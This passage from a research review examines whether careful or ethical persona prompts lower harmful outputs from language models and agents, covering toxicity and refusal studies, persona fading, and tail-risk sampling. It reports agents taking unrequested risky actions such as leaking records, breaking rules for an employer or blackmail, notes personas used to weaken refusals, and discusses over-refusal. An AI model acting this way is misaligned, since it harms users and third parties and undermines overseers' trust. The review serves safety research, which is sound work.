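| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |
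| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |

The toxicity scores fit the view that a persona changes only the model's voice, because they measure wording and the prompt told the model to copy the persona's wording. The response rates fit this view less well, because whether the model answers or declines is a matter of behavior, not wording. Even the generic persona "a normal person" nearly tripled the response rate.

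Of these personas, "a good person" is the closest to the prompt Jermyn proposed for a quantilizer. This persona roughly halved toxicity, but the model answered slightly more of the requests for toxic text. When the model instead continued phrases taken from the web, its output scored the same with this persona as with none.

Newer models still play bad characters, though less faithfully than good ones. The models in *Too Good to be Bad* often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, which lowered their faithfulness scores but could well raise a toxicity score. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 consistently put little weight on care and fairness when they answered a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters. The questionnaire measures only stated values, but Lu and colleagues found large increases in harmful answers with personas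 written to elicit them.

People have also used personas deliberately to weaken refusals. According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a persona can stop a model from refusing even after the internal signal for refusing has formed.

### Persona and wording in four Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated much of the 2023 experiment in Chinese with Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They asked the models for statements about 240 social groups and worded each request six ways, from "say something about" and "say something good about" to requests for something harmful or toxic. They collected over 1.4 million replies.

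All four models refused more often when the request was for something bad, harmful or toxic, and less often when it was for something good. Personas had no consistent effect across models. Most of them lowered refusals in Qwen and Ernie, but their effects were mixed in DeepSeek and weak in Hunyuan. Where the persona's gender made a significant difference, the model refused more often with a female persona.

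Toxicity followed a clearer pattern. Negative personas raised it in all four models, and "a normal person" raised it somewhat less, but the size of the effect varied widely. Qwen, told to be "a hateful person" and asked for something toxic, was typically about nine times as toxic as with no persona. Hunyuan's toxicity as "a horrible person" usually stayed within 1.3 times the default.

Two of the six wordings did not ask for anything negative, so they come closest to testing unprompted toxicity. When Ernie was asked to say something good about a group, its replies were typically more than 40 times as toxic with the persona "a dreadful person" as they were by default. The default toxicity was close to zero, which inflates the ratio, but the persona still introduced toxic text that the request didn't call for.

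The "a good person" persona barely changed toxicity in any model. It lowered refusals in Qwen, Ernie and Hunyuan and raised them in DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effects on refusal and toxicity are "not trivially coupled". But their refusal analysis pools requests for good and bad statements, so fewer refusals could mean either less over-refusal or more compliance with requests for abuse. They also trained their refusal detector only on Qwen's replies, which makes it less reliable for the other three models.

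Liu and colleagues also found that refusals fell over ten repetitions of the same prompts, from about 30% to below 20% in Qwen and from about 20% to 8% in Ernie. They describe this as refusal weakening with repetition. But each request was separate and carried no memory of the others, so repetition cannot have made the model less likely to refuse. The curves probably show the share of prompts that the model had refused every time so far, which cannot rise. If so, many refusals were a matter of chance, and a quantilizer that draws 1,000 samples would find replies that weren't refusals.

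### Better judgment or a lean toward refusing

As with the safety monitor, a prompt that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may improve its judgment of what is harmful or only make it more inclined to refuse. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) presents these as rival hypotheses about safety prompts.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate better discrimination from a general lean. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then:

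d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) calculated d′ and c for 13 models under system prompts with eight different priorities. Moving from prompts that favored direct answers to prompts that favored refusal lowered the average c from 0.553 to 0.302, and c fell in every model. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. Spelling out when to refuse and what to do in doubtful cases also lowered c but did not reliably change d′.

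If d′ is 2.4, close to the averages in the study, a model with c = 0.553 refuses 74% of harmful requests and 4.0% of harmless ones. Lowering c to 0.302 raises these rates to 82% and 6.7%. A safety test that used only harmful requests would show the eight-point gain but not the rise in over-refusal. To reach 82% without refusing more harmless requests, the model would need a d′ of about 2.65.

These prompts gave instructions rather than roles, so "You are a careful expert" might work differently, though a persona that only made the model more hesitant would produce the same pattern. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to detect changes of a few percentage points.

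The scoring may also undervalue carefulness. Prompts that favored clarification increased the share of replies asking a clarifying question from 32% to 47%, but the analysis counted asking one in response to a harmful request as a failure to refuse. A careful expert might well ask what someone wants a chemical for before deciding whether to help. This scoring rule may partly explain why the clarification prompts had a slightly lower d′ than the prompts for direct answers.

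No published test seems to give a model an explicitly careful or ethical role in its prompt and count both how often it answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The nearest results conflict. Gupta and Tanwisuth cite earlier work in which safety-oriented system prompts increased both correct refusals and over-refusals, which suggests that the prompts made models more likely to refuse in general. The "helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" sentence is better evidence of improved judgment, because in the two larger models it raised refusals of unsafe requests with little loss of help on harmless ones. But that experiment put the sentence in the model's own reasoning, whereas a persona prompt comes before the reasoning.

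Other personas can raise over-refusal without any instruction to be cautious. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 demographic personas, such as "a Muslim person", on 16 open models. The models were asked to judge the logic, politeness or offensiveness of short texts, so every refusal was unnecessary. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates with personas fell from 87% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.1% in a small Llama 3.2, but rose from 0.2% in the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to 13% in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The Gemma 2 model refused almost no requests without a persona.

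Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Some of their prompts asked how a member of a group would label a text instead of telling the model to be that person. The refusals may therefore come from training against speaking for a group, which would not apply to a careful chemist persona.

### How a persona fades over a conversation

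All of these experiments measured replies to isolated requests. *Persistent Personas?*, from December 2025, followed personas through conversations of just over 100 rounds. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size is undisclosed, and two models each from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron families, which ranged from 4 to 49 billion parameters. The eight personas were fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000. The character's description stayed in the system message throughout the conversation.

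The researchers ran two kinds of conversation with each model. In one, an interviewer asked about the character's life and opinions, and in the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a travel plan or a recipe. They generated each conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time, then cut it at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and added an XSTest question after each cut. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. They did the same with no persona. A judge model identified the refusals, and its labels matched a human rater's on 98% of a sample.

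At the start, the models answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones with personas than without. Because both kinds of error increased, d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, must have fallen. These personas made refusals less discriminating, since a general shift toward refusing or complying would have increased only one kind of error.

Some of the errors came from the model playing its character. Gemini, as the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying she was not a Disney character's personal assistant. HAL's description includes a famous refusal as his catchphrase. In the other direction, the judge counted any reply without an explicit refusal as compliance. When someone asked how to snipe a politician, Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's faults, which counted as compliance but did no harm. The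 initial rise in harmful compliance may therefore be smaller than the refusal counts suggest. But Lestat at first answered a question about causing pain that he later refused, so the replies were not all comic.

As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests, approaching their default rates. Refusals of harmless requests fell when the user had been making ordinary requests, but rose during the interviews, moving away from the default rates. After 102 rounds, for example, Gemma, playing Mary Sibley, refused to help the user stage a massacre for a television show, a request it had answered at the start.

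The personas faded faster during ordinary requests than in the interviews. With ordinary requests, scores for staying in character had dropped significantly by about the seventh round and never recovered, while in the interviews they were significantly lower only near the end. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a model's replies with a persona from its replies without one. All the conversations fit within the length of text that the models could process. Larger models kept their personas better, but they also changed significantly.

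The general return to default behavior is hard to explain if a persona selects a demonstrator, because a hundred replies in character should be strong evidence about who is speaking and make the model more certain of the author. That view can explain why the persona lasted longer in the interviews, since interview answers reveal much more about a character than a shortbread recipe does. But the overall result fits better with the view that training sets a model's conduct and a persona description only counteracts it temporarily.

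### What fading means for a long task

An agent's hours-long task resembles the conversations with ordinary requests more than the interviews. If the agent's persona fades, the imagined demonstrator changes during the task, and so does the base distribution. A harm rate measured on first replies would then apply only to the start of the task.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each one the default model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing serious harm. A careful persona cuts this to 1 in 10 million. If the persona lasts, the expected number of harmful actions in the whole task falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. If it works for only the first ten steps, the expected number falls only to about 1 in 1,100. That persona would prevent 99% of the harm in a short test but only about 10% in the full task. Choosing each step with a quantilizer at q = 0.01 could multiply these expected numbers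 by 100, to 1 in 1,000 if the persona lasts and about 1 in 11 if it doesn't.

Assuming such a sudden and complete loss is pessimistic, since more than half of the distinguishing word patterns remained after 100 rounds. A careful expert is also much closer to the default assistant than a vampire is, so a model may have less trouble staying in character. The agent's earlier actions could also sustain the persona. If it has checked for a backup before each of its first ten deletions, the transcript shows a careful administrator even if the original description has lost its influence. *Persistent Personas?* doesn't show whether this happens, because its users jumped between unrelated requests and its models took no actions.

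The gradual return to default behavior would also be hard to notice. It is obvious when a model playing Lestat stops talking like a vampire, but a model whose careful persona fades is still polite and competent, and its ordinary replies look much the same. To find the change, a tester would have to sample the same decision many times at several points in the task.

Starting a fresh conversation for each step, with a short summary of the work so far, should prevent fading caused by a long transcript. But it would also keep the model as it was in the first round, and the eight fictional characters answered more harmful requests in that round than in any later one.

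## Do careful personas act more carefully when the model is an agent?

When a model works as an agent, researchers can record its choices as well as how carefully it talks. MACHIAVELLI, an early test of this kind, is a collection of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The player reads a scene, picks an action from a menu, and earns points for reaching goals. Labels on the scenes mark deception, theft, killing and other harms, so each playthrough yields both a score and a count of violations. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only to win points did best at the games and behaved worst, and GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between ethics and success.

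Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4 two prompts, one plain and one that also appealed to it to be a good and moral person. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of prompt on ten of the games with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The moral appeal lowered violations from 103.6 to 97.0, on a scale where random play scores 100. Points fell slightly, from 12.8 to 12.4. Stealing became less common, but deception did not, and spying increased.

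This is weak evidence about moral prompts. Random play earned 12.0 points, so the model was hardly pursuing the goals, and there was little ruthless behavior for the moral prompt to reduce. By comparison, an agent trained on the games earned 29.7 points and scored 162 for violations.

Carefulness matters most when it lowers the agent's payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put models into repeated games in which a moral norm conflicted with the player's own payoff. Even when the prompt made the moral context explicit, the models often ignored it, particularly when acting morally meant giving up a lot of payoff. The same conflict arises for a quantilizer whenever the harmful action has a higher proxy score than the harmless ones.

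### Risky actions that nobody asked for

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 models in 1,396 scenarios that, like the server example, contain no malicious request. In one, an assistant that summarizes patient records falls behind while ambulances are arriving. It can keep working, or it can send the records to an outside service to save time. Every scenario offers a safe option. The agent can make up to ten tool calls, and a judge model then reads its reasoning and actions. The study reports two rates:

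- The risky-action rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent takes the risky action, through a tool call or in its final message.
- The consideration rate is the share in which the agent at least considers the risky action in its written reasoning. It includes the cases where the agent goes on to take it.

These averaged 20.9% and 24.8% across the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risky-action rate, 10.7%. The rate varied widely with the kind of harm, from 0.3% for blackmail to 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data.

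GPT-4.1 took risky actions much more often than it approved of them. When asked about the ethics of a described risky action, it approved 3.25% of the time. When offered a choice between that action and a safe one, it picked the risky one 13.5% of the time. As an agent in the full scenario, it took the risky action 20% of the time.

The persona experiment used only GPT-4.1, on 400 of the scenarios. Its eight personas formed four pairs of opposites, none of them malicious:

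| Safety-friendly persona | Risky-action rate | Opposite persona | Risky-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 17.00% | Risk-tolerant | 25.75% |
| Public-first | 17.00% | Self-first | 21.75% |
| Long-term | 17.25% | Short-term | 20.00% |
| Meticulous | 19.25% | Flexible | 19.50% |
| Average | 17.62% | Average | 21.75% |

Every pair of personas came out in the expected order. The 8.75-point gap between the risk-averse and risk-tolerant personas is too large to put down to chance. But about two thirds of it comes from the risk-tolerant persona raising the rate of risky outcomes above the model's default of 20%, and the rest comes from the risk-averse persona lowering it. The meticulous persona, who verifies assumptions and keeps clear documentation, is the closest of the eight to a careful expert, and it prevented three risky outcomes in 400.

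A safety prompt that described a responsible assistant and told the model to avoid legally or ethically questionable behavior did no better than the best personas. With this prompt, the risky-action rate fell to 17%. About 32 scenarios changed from risky to safe, and about 20 changed from safe to risky. Chen, Su and colleagues suggest that the prompt caused the new failures, but those failures could also be ordinary variation between runs, since the temperature was 0.7. If the prompt had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. The risk-averse persona had the same net gain of 12 scenarios, so its advantage over no persona is probably about as uncertain.

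With all eight personas, the consideration rate was only 2 to 3.75 points above the risky-action rate. The cautious personas therefore seem to have made GPT-4.1 think of the risky action less often, rather than making it much better at rejecting the idea. That would suit a quantilizer, which can't pick an action that the model never proposes. However, a model may consider an option without writing it down.

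The improvement is still far too small to matter for the guarantee, because at q = 0.01 the ceiling reaches 1 when the base distribution's harm rate is 1%. But these averages cover very different situations. In 577 of the 1,396 scenarios, none of the 21 models took the risky action.

### A cautious player who attacks more often

Board games give a cleaner record of choices, because a program can compute exactly what each move does. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) used Ludo, in which players roll a die and race four pieces each around a board. Landing on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to its base, unless it is on a safe square. Jain and Kumar gave six models 480 board positions under five conditions: no persona, or an aggressive, greedy, cautious or unforgiving player. They told the cautious player to prioritize safe squares and avoid risky positions.

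In 40 of the positions, the model could either capture a piece or move to a safe square. The models chose to capture this often:

| Model | No persona | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 88% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 63% | 71% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 40% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 11% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 9% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 15% | 20% |

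The cautious persona made Gemma and Scout more cautious and Claude 3.5 Haiku less cautious. But the aggressive, greedy and unforgiving personas moved each model in the same direction as the cautious one had, so having a persona seems to have mattered more than its content.

Comparing the cautious persona with the aggressive one removes this effect. In this comparison, four models captured less often as the cautious player, by 3 to 10 percentage points, while Haiku and Qwen-Plus captured more often. Each rate is based on at most 40 positions, and fewer where a model made illegal moves, so most of these differences amount to only a few positions.

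The models may not always have been able to identify the cautious move. They had to work out the legal moves and name a piece before giving a reason, so they couldn't reason in writing first. Without a persona, only 40% to 46% of their choices matched those of a player that searches several moves ahead. That player captured in 98% of the positions in the table, so Haiku played better by not following the persona description. Models that reason before acting might follow the description more closely.

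Jain and Kumar conclude that developers should give concrete instructions instead of vague styles, citing the greedy persona, which names a goal and had the strongest effects. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the cautious and aggressive descriptions also name concrete priorities. Under the greedy description, getting pieces to the finish matters more than capturing, yet in their own results DeepSeek and Gemma still captured every time they had to choose between the two.

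### Roles that say nothing about how to act

A bare role label gives the model no instructions to follow, so it tests more cleanly whether a persona brings habits with it. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave three models 23 such labels, covering gender, origin, religion and profession. The agents then did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a card game, queried databases and ran commands on an operating system.

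Scores changed most on the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a label and 45.0 when the prompt said it was from Africa. Scores on operating-system and database tasks usually changed by only a few points. Professional labels had no consistent effect on the household tasks, where "doctor" helped DeepSeek, while Qwen3 did best as a student and worse as a developer.

Card-game scores fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of a model with a race or origin, including most of those with "White" or "from Europe". The learned social stereotypes to which Cao and colleagues attribute the losses may therefore be only part of the cause. The label came in a short opening exchange between user and assistant. The runs without a persona had no such exchange, so the exchange itself may have caused some of the losses. A neutral exchange of the same length would have shown how much. The study also gives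 no margins of error.

The operating-system tasks most resemble the server example, and their stability is mildly reassuring about competence. But the score measures only whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that checks for a backup first would get the same mark as one that doesn't.

### Whether a personality survives a change of task

Nobody can test an imagined demonstrator in every situation it will face, so its carefulness has to carry over from one task to another. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games to test whether personalities carry over in this way. The games have the same stages and the same four kinds of action (reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around). Only the story differs, with the agent tracing a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a stolen diamond.

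Three models played the games with ten personas, each about 80 words long, in 1,890 sessions. The personas described ways of learning, such as "methodical" or "hands-on", and did not change between games. The game's story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the outbreak game, read most in the computer fault game and ran the most tests in the theft game. For most of the models, the favored action was associated with lower success in the outbreak and theft games, so these habits were not simply good strategy.

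Personas did matter within a single game. With Llama 3.1 70B in the outbreak game, success rates ranged from 0% for some personas to 100% for others. But a program trained to recognize the ten personas by their behavior in one game identified them in a game with a different story only 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. Ten styles of learning are more alike than a cautious and a reckless administrator, so a wider range of personas would have explained more. The finding that a persona's effects did not carry over between settings is harder to dismiss. A tester who found that a careful persona checks its work in computer support could not assume that it would do so in a hospital.

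The personas that carried over between games tended to have a distinctive way of acting. One description said that the agent preferred learning through "conversation" and "discussion", and agents with this persona talked more than average in all three games. Wang, Lester and Srivastava then rewrote the description without those words, using phrases such as "intersubjective knowledge construction". The persona's consistency, measured as the average correlation between its distinctive behavior in different games, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. They attribute the drop to the loss of concrete action words, but the new text is also full of academic jargon, so the model may just have had more trouble understanding it. The number of action words in a description did not reliably predict which personas would carry over. The quick, intuitive persona was the second most consistent, although its description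 had no action words.

Direct orders had a stronger effect, but the story still influenced what the model did. When the researchers told GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on reading, talking or testing, it did more of the required action in eight of nine combinations of order and game. The required action's share of all actions still varied between games by 17 to 27 percentage points.

### Ethical principles and rules in the prompt

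An ethical advisor should choose well when an employer's interests conflict with the rules. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 16 such conflicts. In one, a security agent discovers a data theft, and reporting it could cost the company a $1.2 billion contract. The agent has three tools for following the rules and three for breaking them, and a run counts as a violation if it ends with the final rule-breaking act. In the loyalty scenarios, the standard prompt also includes an instruction to put one party's interests first, even if that means bypassing restrictions.

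The researchers added several kinds of ethical statement to the prompt of one model, Qwen3-235B. They did this in two versions of the experiment. In the main one, the rule-breaking tools triggered warnings but worked, while in an earlier one the simulated environment refused to run them. The violation rates were:

| Added to the prompt | Tools give warnings | Tools refuse to run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3% | 79.7% |
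| Maximize overall welfare | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Be loyal, reliable and obedient | 92.9% | 69.9% |
| Follow the rules whatever the outcome | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| You bear full responsibility | 57.6% | 62.8% |

The appeal to overall welfare was the most harmful addition in one version and the most helpful in the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that weighing consequences favors compliance when violations get blocked and excuses violations when they don't. The effect of the statement about loyalty and obedience also reversed. The paper labels that statement virtue ethics, but it is a poor test of an ethical advisor because it prescribes devotion to the party whose interests conflict with the rules. None of the statements prescribed honesty or prudence.

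The order to follow rules lowered the violation rate in both versions, by 4.7 and 7.8 points. The effect is consistent but small, and the experiment is noisy. Under what appear to be the same standard settings, the model's violation rate was 70.3%, 86.4% and 90.8% in three parts of the paper. Making the agent responsible for its decisions helped more than the order did. So did replacing the instruction to bypass restrictions with a vaguer goal, which lowered the rate by 26.1 and 18.0 points. Removing a bad instruction therefore reduced violations more dependably than adding a moral principle.

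Counting only completed violations can also hide worsening behavior. When the tools would not run, the loyalty statement lowered the violation rate by about ten points, but the share of runs in which the agent never tried a rule-breaking tool also fell, from 19.6% to 7.7%.

These experiments give some support to the usual advice to tell an agent what to do instead of what to be. "Check that a recent backup exists before deleting anything" will probably change an agent's actions more reliably than "You are a careful systems administrator". But such rules can't replace the imagined demonstrator. A rule covers only dangers its author has thought of, and the author could usually put those into the proxy score as well. The quantilizer needs a demonstrator who avoids the harms nobody listed, so the prompt has to rely on a general trait such as carefulness, and prompts of that kind worked least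 reliably here.

### How the three views fare

The best evidence for the idea that a persona selects a demonstrator comes from GPT-4.1. Although the risk-averse description doesn't mention patient records or falsified reports, the agent took fewer risky actions overall with it than with the opposite description, as a cautious person would. The investigation games count against the idea because the personas were mostly not recognizable from one story to another. The story's strong effect isn't itself an objection, since real people also behave differently at a help desk and at a crime scene, but a methodical person should still be recognizable in both places.

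Training seems to determine how an agent acts when its persona is close to the default assistant. The meticulous persona acted almost exactly like GPT-4.1 with no persona, and ANIMASK similarly found that personas changed only a minority of characters' choices. But training doesn't determine conduct entirely, because the risk-tolerant persona changed it substantially even though its prompt didn't ask for anything harmful. It seems easier to make a model bolder with a persona than more careful, much as it was easier to make it less knowledgeable than more expert.

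If personas only strengthen what fine-tuning taught, a cautious persona should help most with harms that training already discourages. Blackmail is so rare by default that there is almost none to prevent. Most of the remaining risk comes from disclosing data and deceiving people, which training evidently discourages only weakly. The small gains in *The Shadow Self* fit this explanation, but it reports persona results only as totals across all kinds of harm. Separate results for each kind would be a much better test, preferably on newer models, since every model in these persona experiments dates from 2025 or earlier.

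## Does a persona change the tail of sampled behavior?

No published study seems to have measured whether telling a model to be a careful expert or an ethical advisor makes its rarest harmful outputs rarer. Researchers who test personas for harm usually sample at most a few dozen replies per prompt, and those who sample thousands have not compared replies with and without a persona. A quantilizer discards most of what the model produces, so a test would also have to record more than harm.

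### Harmful outputs that also score well

A persona makes a quantilizer safer only if it changes the top slice of the distribution, from which the quantilizer picks. The quantilizer's harm rate is the share of that slice that is harmful:

quantilizer's harm rate = P(output is harmful and in the top q by score) / q

The 1/q bound follows because this joint probability can't exceed the overall harm rate, but it can be far smaller.

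Suppose that q = 0.01 and a persona halves the model's harm rate from 2% to 1%. The effect on the quantilizer depends on which harmful outputs the persona removes:

| | No persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful outputs | 2% | 1% |
| **If harmful outputs score like the rest** | | |
| Harmful and in the top 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer's harm rate | 2% | 1% |
| **If the persona removes only low-scoring harm** | | |
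| Harmful and in the top 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Quantilizer's harm rate | 80% | 80% |

In the lower case, the persona cuts low-scoring harmful outputs from 1.2% to 0.2% and doesn't change the rate of high-scoring ones. A tester who counted harm over all samples would report a halving, but the quantilizer would never have picked the outputs that disappeared. A careful persona might well have this effect, preventing clumsy mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder and freeing almost no space, but not the drastic shortcut that frees the most space.

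A persona can lower the model's harm rate and still raise the quantilizer's, because it also changes how many harmless outputs rank high enough to be sampled. Suppose that on the server task, 1.5% of the default model's outputs are legitimate clean-ups that free over 60 gigabytes, 0.5% delete logs the company needs and free 50 gigabytes, and the rest free less. The top 1% contains only legitimate clean-ups, so the quantilizer never deletes the logs. A careful persona halves the log deletions to 0.25%, but it also asks permission before most large clean-ups, which reduces those to 0.5%. Every log deletion then falls within the top 1%, and the quantilizer deletes the logs a quarter of the time. The 1/q ceiling on the quantilizer's harm rate fell from 50% to 25%, while the actual rate rose from 0 to 25%.

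To check for this, a researcher needs both the harm label and the proxy score for each output. Each playthrough of the MACHIAVELLI games produces both points and violations, but separate averages for the two cannot show whether the most harmful playthroughs also earned the most points.

### How little a small sample rules out

If n independent samples contain no harmful output, the largest harm rate p still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n.

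| Samples, none harmful | Harm rate still plausible | Ceiling for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 25 | 11% | 100% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The Wharton researchers ran 25 trials per question, more than most persona studies did. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of personas and safety, averaged many of its figures over eight subject areas with three runs in each. The average of all 24 runs is useful, but it gives little information about any one area unless the risk is the same in all of them.

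Personas can also have the same average and still behave differently. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), Qwen3-8B had an average safety rate of 78.5% in each of five roles: mother, father, teacher, school principal and scientist. It did better as a mother than as a principal on offensive content (86% against 77%) and worse on politically sensitive requests (64% against 77%). Each category had only about 22 requests, so these gaps amount to two or three replies and could easily be noise. The study is too small to distinguish the roles even on fairly common failures.

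Some researchers record the worst of several samples instead of the average. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) drew 25 continuations of each prompt and reported the expected maximum toxicity and the chance that at least one continuation was toxic. For harmless prompts, that chance was close to or above 50% in all five models tested. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance over 25 samples would mean only 2.7% of continuations were toxic. A worst-of-25 measure therefore reveals behavior that an average might hide, but a quantilizer would need harmful behavior to be far rarer than a few percent of samples.

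Greedy decoding can miss harmful replies that are common under sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt to which a model gave a safe greedy reply, but 3 of 16 sampled replies were harmful. If the true rate is near 19%, a batch of 16 will contain at least one harmful reply about 97% of the time. The prompt was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

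### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this on a much larger scale. They sent 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, to five fine-tuned models of up to about 14 billion parameters, using none of the usual tricks for getting around safety training. One request asked how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They drew 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1, plus one by greedy decoding. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

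| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Many of these requests would pass any ordinary safety test, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make the rare harmful replies to them up to 100 times as common.

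Mistakes by the judge may account for part of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, even a model that never gave a harmful reply would appear to give one on 63% of requests. The result for Olmo limits this explanation, because false alarms can have affected at most 17.9% of its requests. Unless the judge makes many more mistakes on the other models' replies, most of the increase for Qwen and the two Llama models must be real.

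The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe under greedy decoding. When Angell and colleagues drew a moderate number of samples, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request, Llama gave harmful replies to more requests. The ranking of two persona prompts for the same model could reverse in the same way, and a developer who compared them on 100 samples would then choose the more dangerous one.

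These were all requests for something harmful, whereas nobody asks the server agent to delete the backups. To study faults that users don't ask for, Angell and colleagues gave two of the models 20 leading questions for each of two traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Sycophancy was much rarer. They used leading questions because a typical harmless prompt triggers these faults too rarely to check an estimate by ordinary sampling. Unprompted harm in an agent would be hard to measure for the same reason.

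### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. Rewording often changed the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite.

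Taking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect, because some will be too high by chance. But when the researchers directly sampled replies to the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear sooner than with the original wording.

As with accuracy scores, then, comparing one persona prompt with no persona provides very little evidence about personas in general. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answers that shares its title with the safety study, similarly found that even closely related personas often led the same model to different answers, although the correct answers did not depend on the persona.

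### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues drew over three million replies from each model, which would be very expensive with a large model. They used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, for most of their estimates. It draws samples from a second model that produces the harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

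Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and r(x) the probability that the second model does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not. For k outputs x₁, …, xₖ drawn from the second model:

estimated harm rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model deletes the backups once in 100,000 tries and the second model does so once in ten. Among 1,000 samples from the second model, about 100 will delete the backups. If each of those samples is 10,000 times less likely under the original model, it counts as 1/10,000 of a deletion. The original model's estimated deletion rate is then 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 tries to see one deletion.

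The same formula can estimate how often outputs are both harmful and in the top q by proxy score, which is what matters for a quantilizer. We replace h(x) with a label that is 1 only for those outputs. The cutoff for the top q is easy to find, because with q = 0.01 about 100 of 10,000 ordinary samples lie above it.

On average, the estimate is correct for any second model that can produce every output the original can. But a single estimate may be badly wrong if the second model rarely produces some kinds of harmful output. It will usually be too low, and occasionally much too high, when one of those rare outputs is sampled and given a very large weight. In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling agreed with ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

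Independent tests were less favorable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. In three categories of harm, the average estimates differed by 31%, 44% and 129% from reference rates based on 10,000 ordinary samples. These harms were not very rare, with reference rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. Errors of this size could hide the effect of a persona that halves the rate of harm, but they matter little if the persona cuts it a hundredfold.

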